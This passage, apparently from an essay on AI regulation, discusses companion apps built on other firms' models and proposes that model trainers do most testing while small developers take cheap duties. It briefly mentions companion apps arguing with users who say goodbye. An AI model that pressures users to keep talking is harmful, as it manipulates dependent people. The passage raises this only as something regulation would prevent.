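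That answer leaves a gap for companion apps. A small developer can build one on somebody else's model, and its users may depend on it more than ChatGPT's users depend on ChatGPT. Regulators could require the company that trains the underlying model to do most of the testing, and give small developers a few cheap duties, such as making sure the app doesn't argue when users say goodbye.
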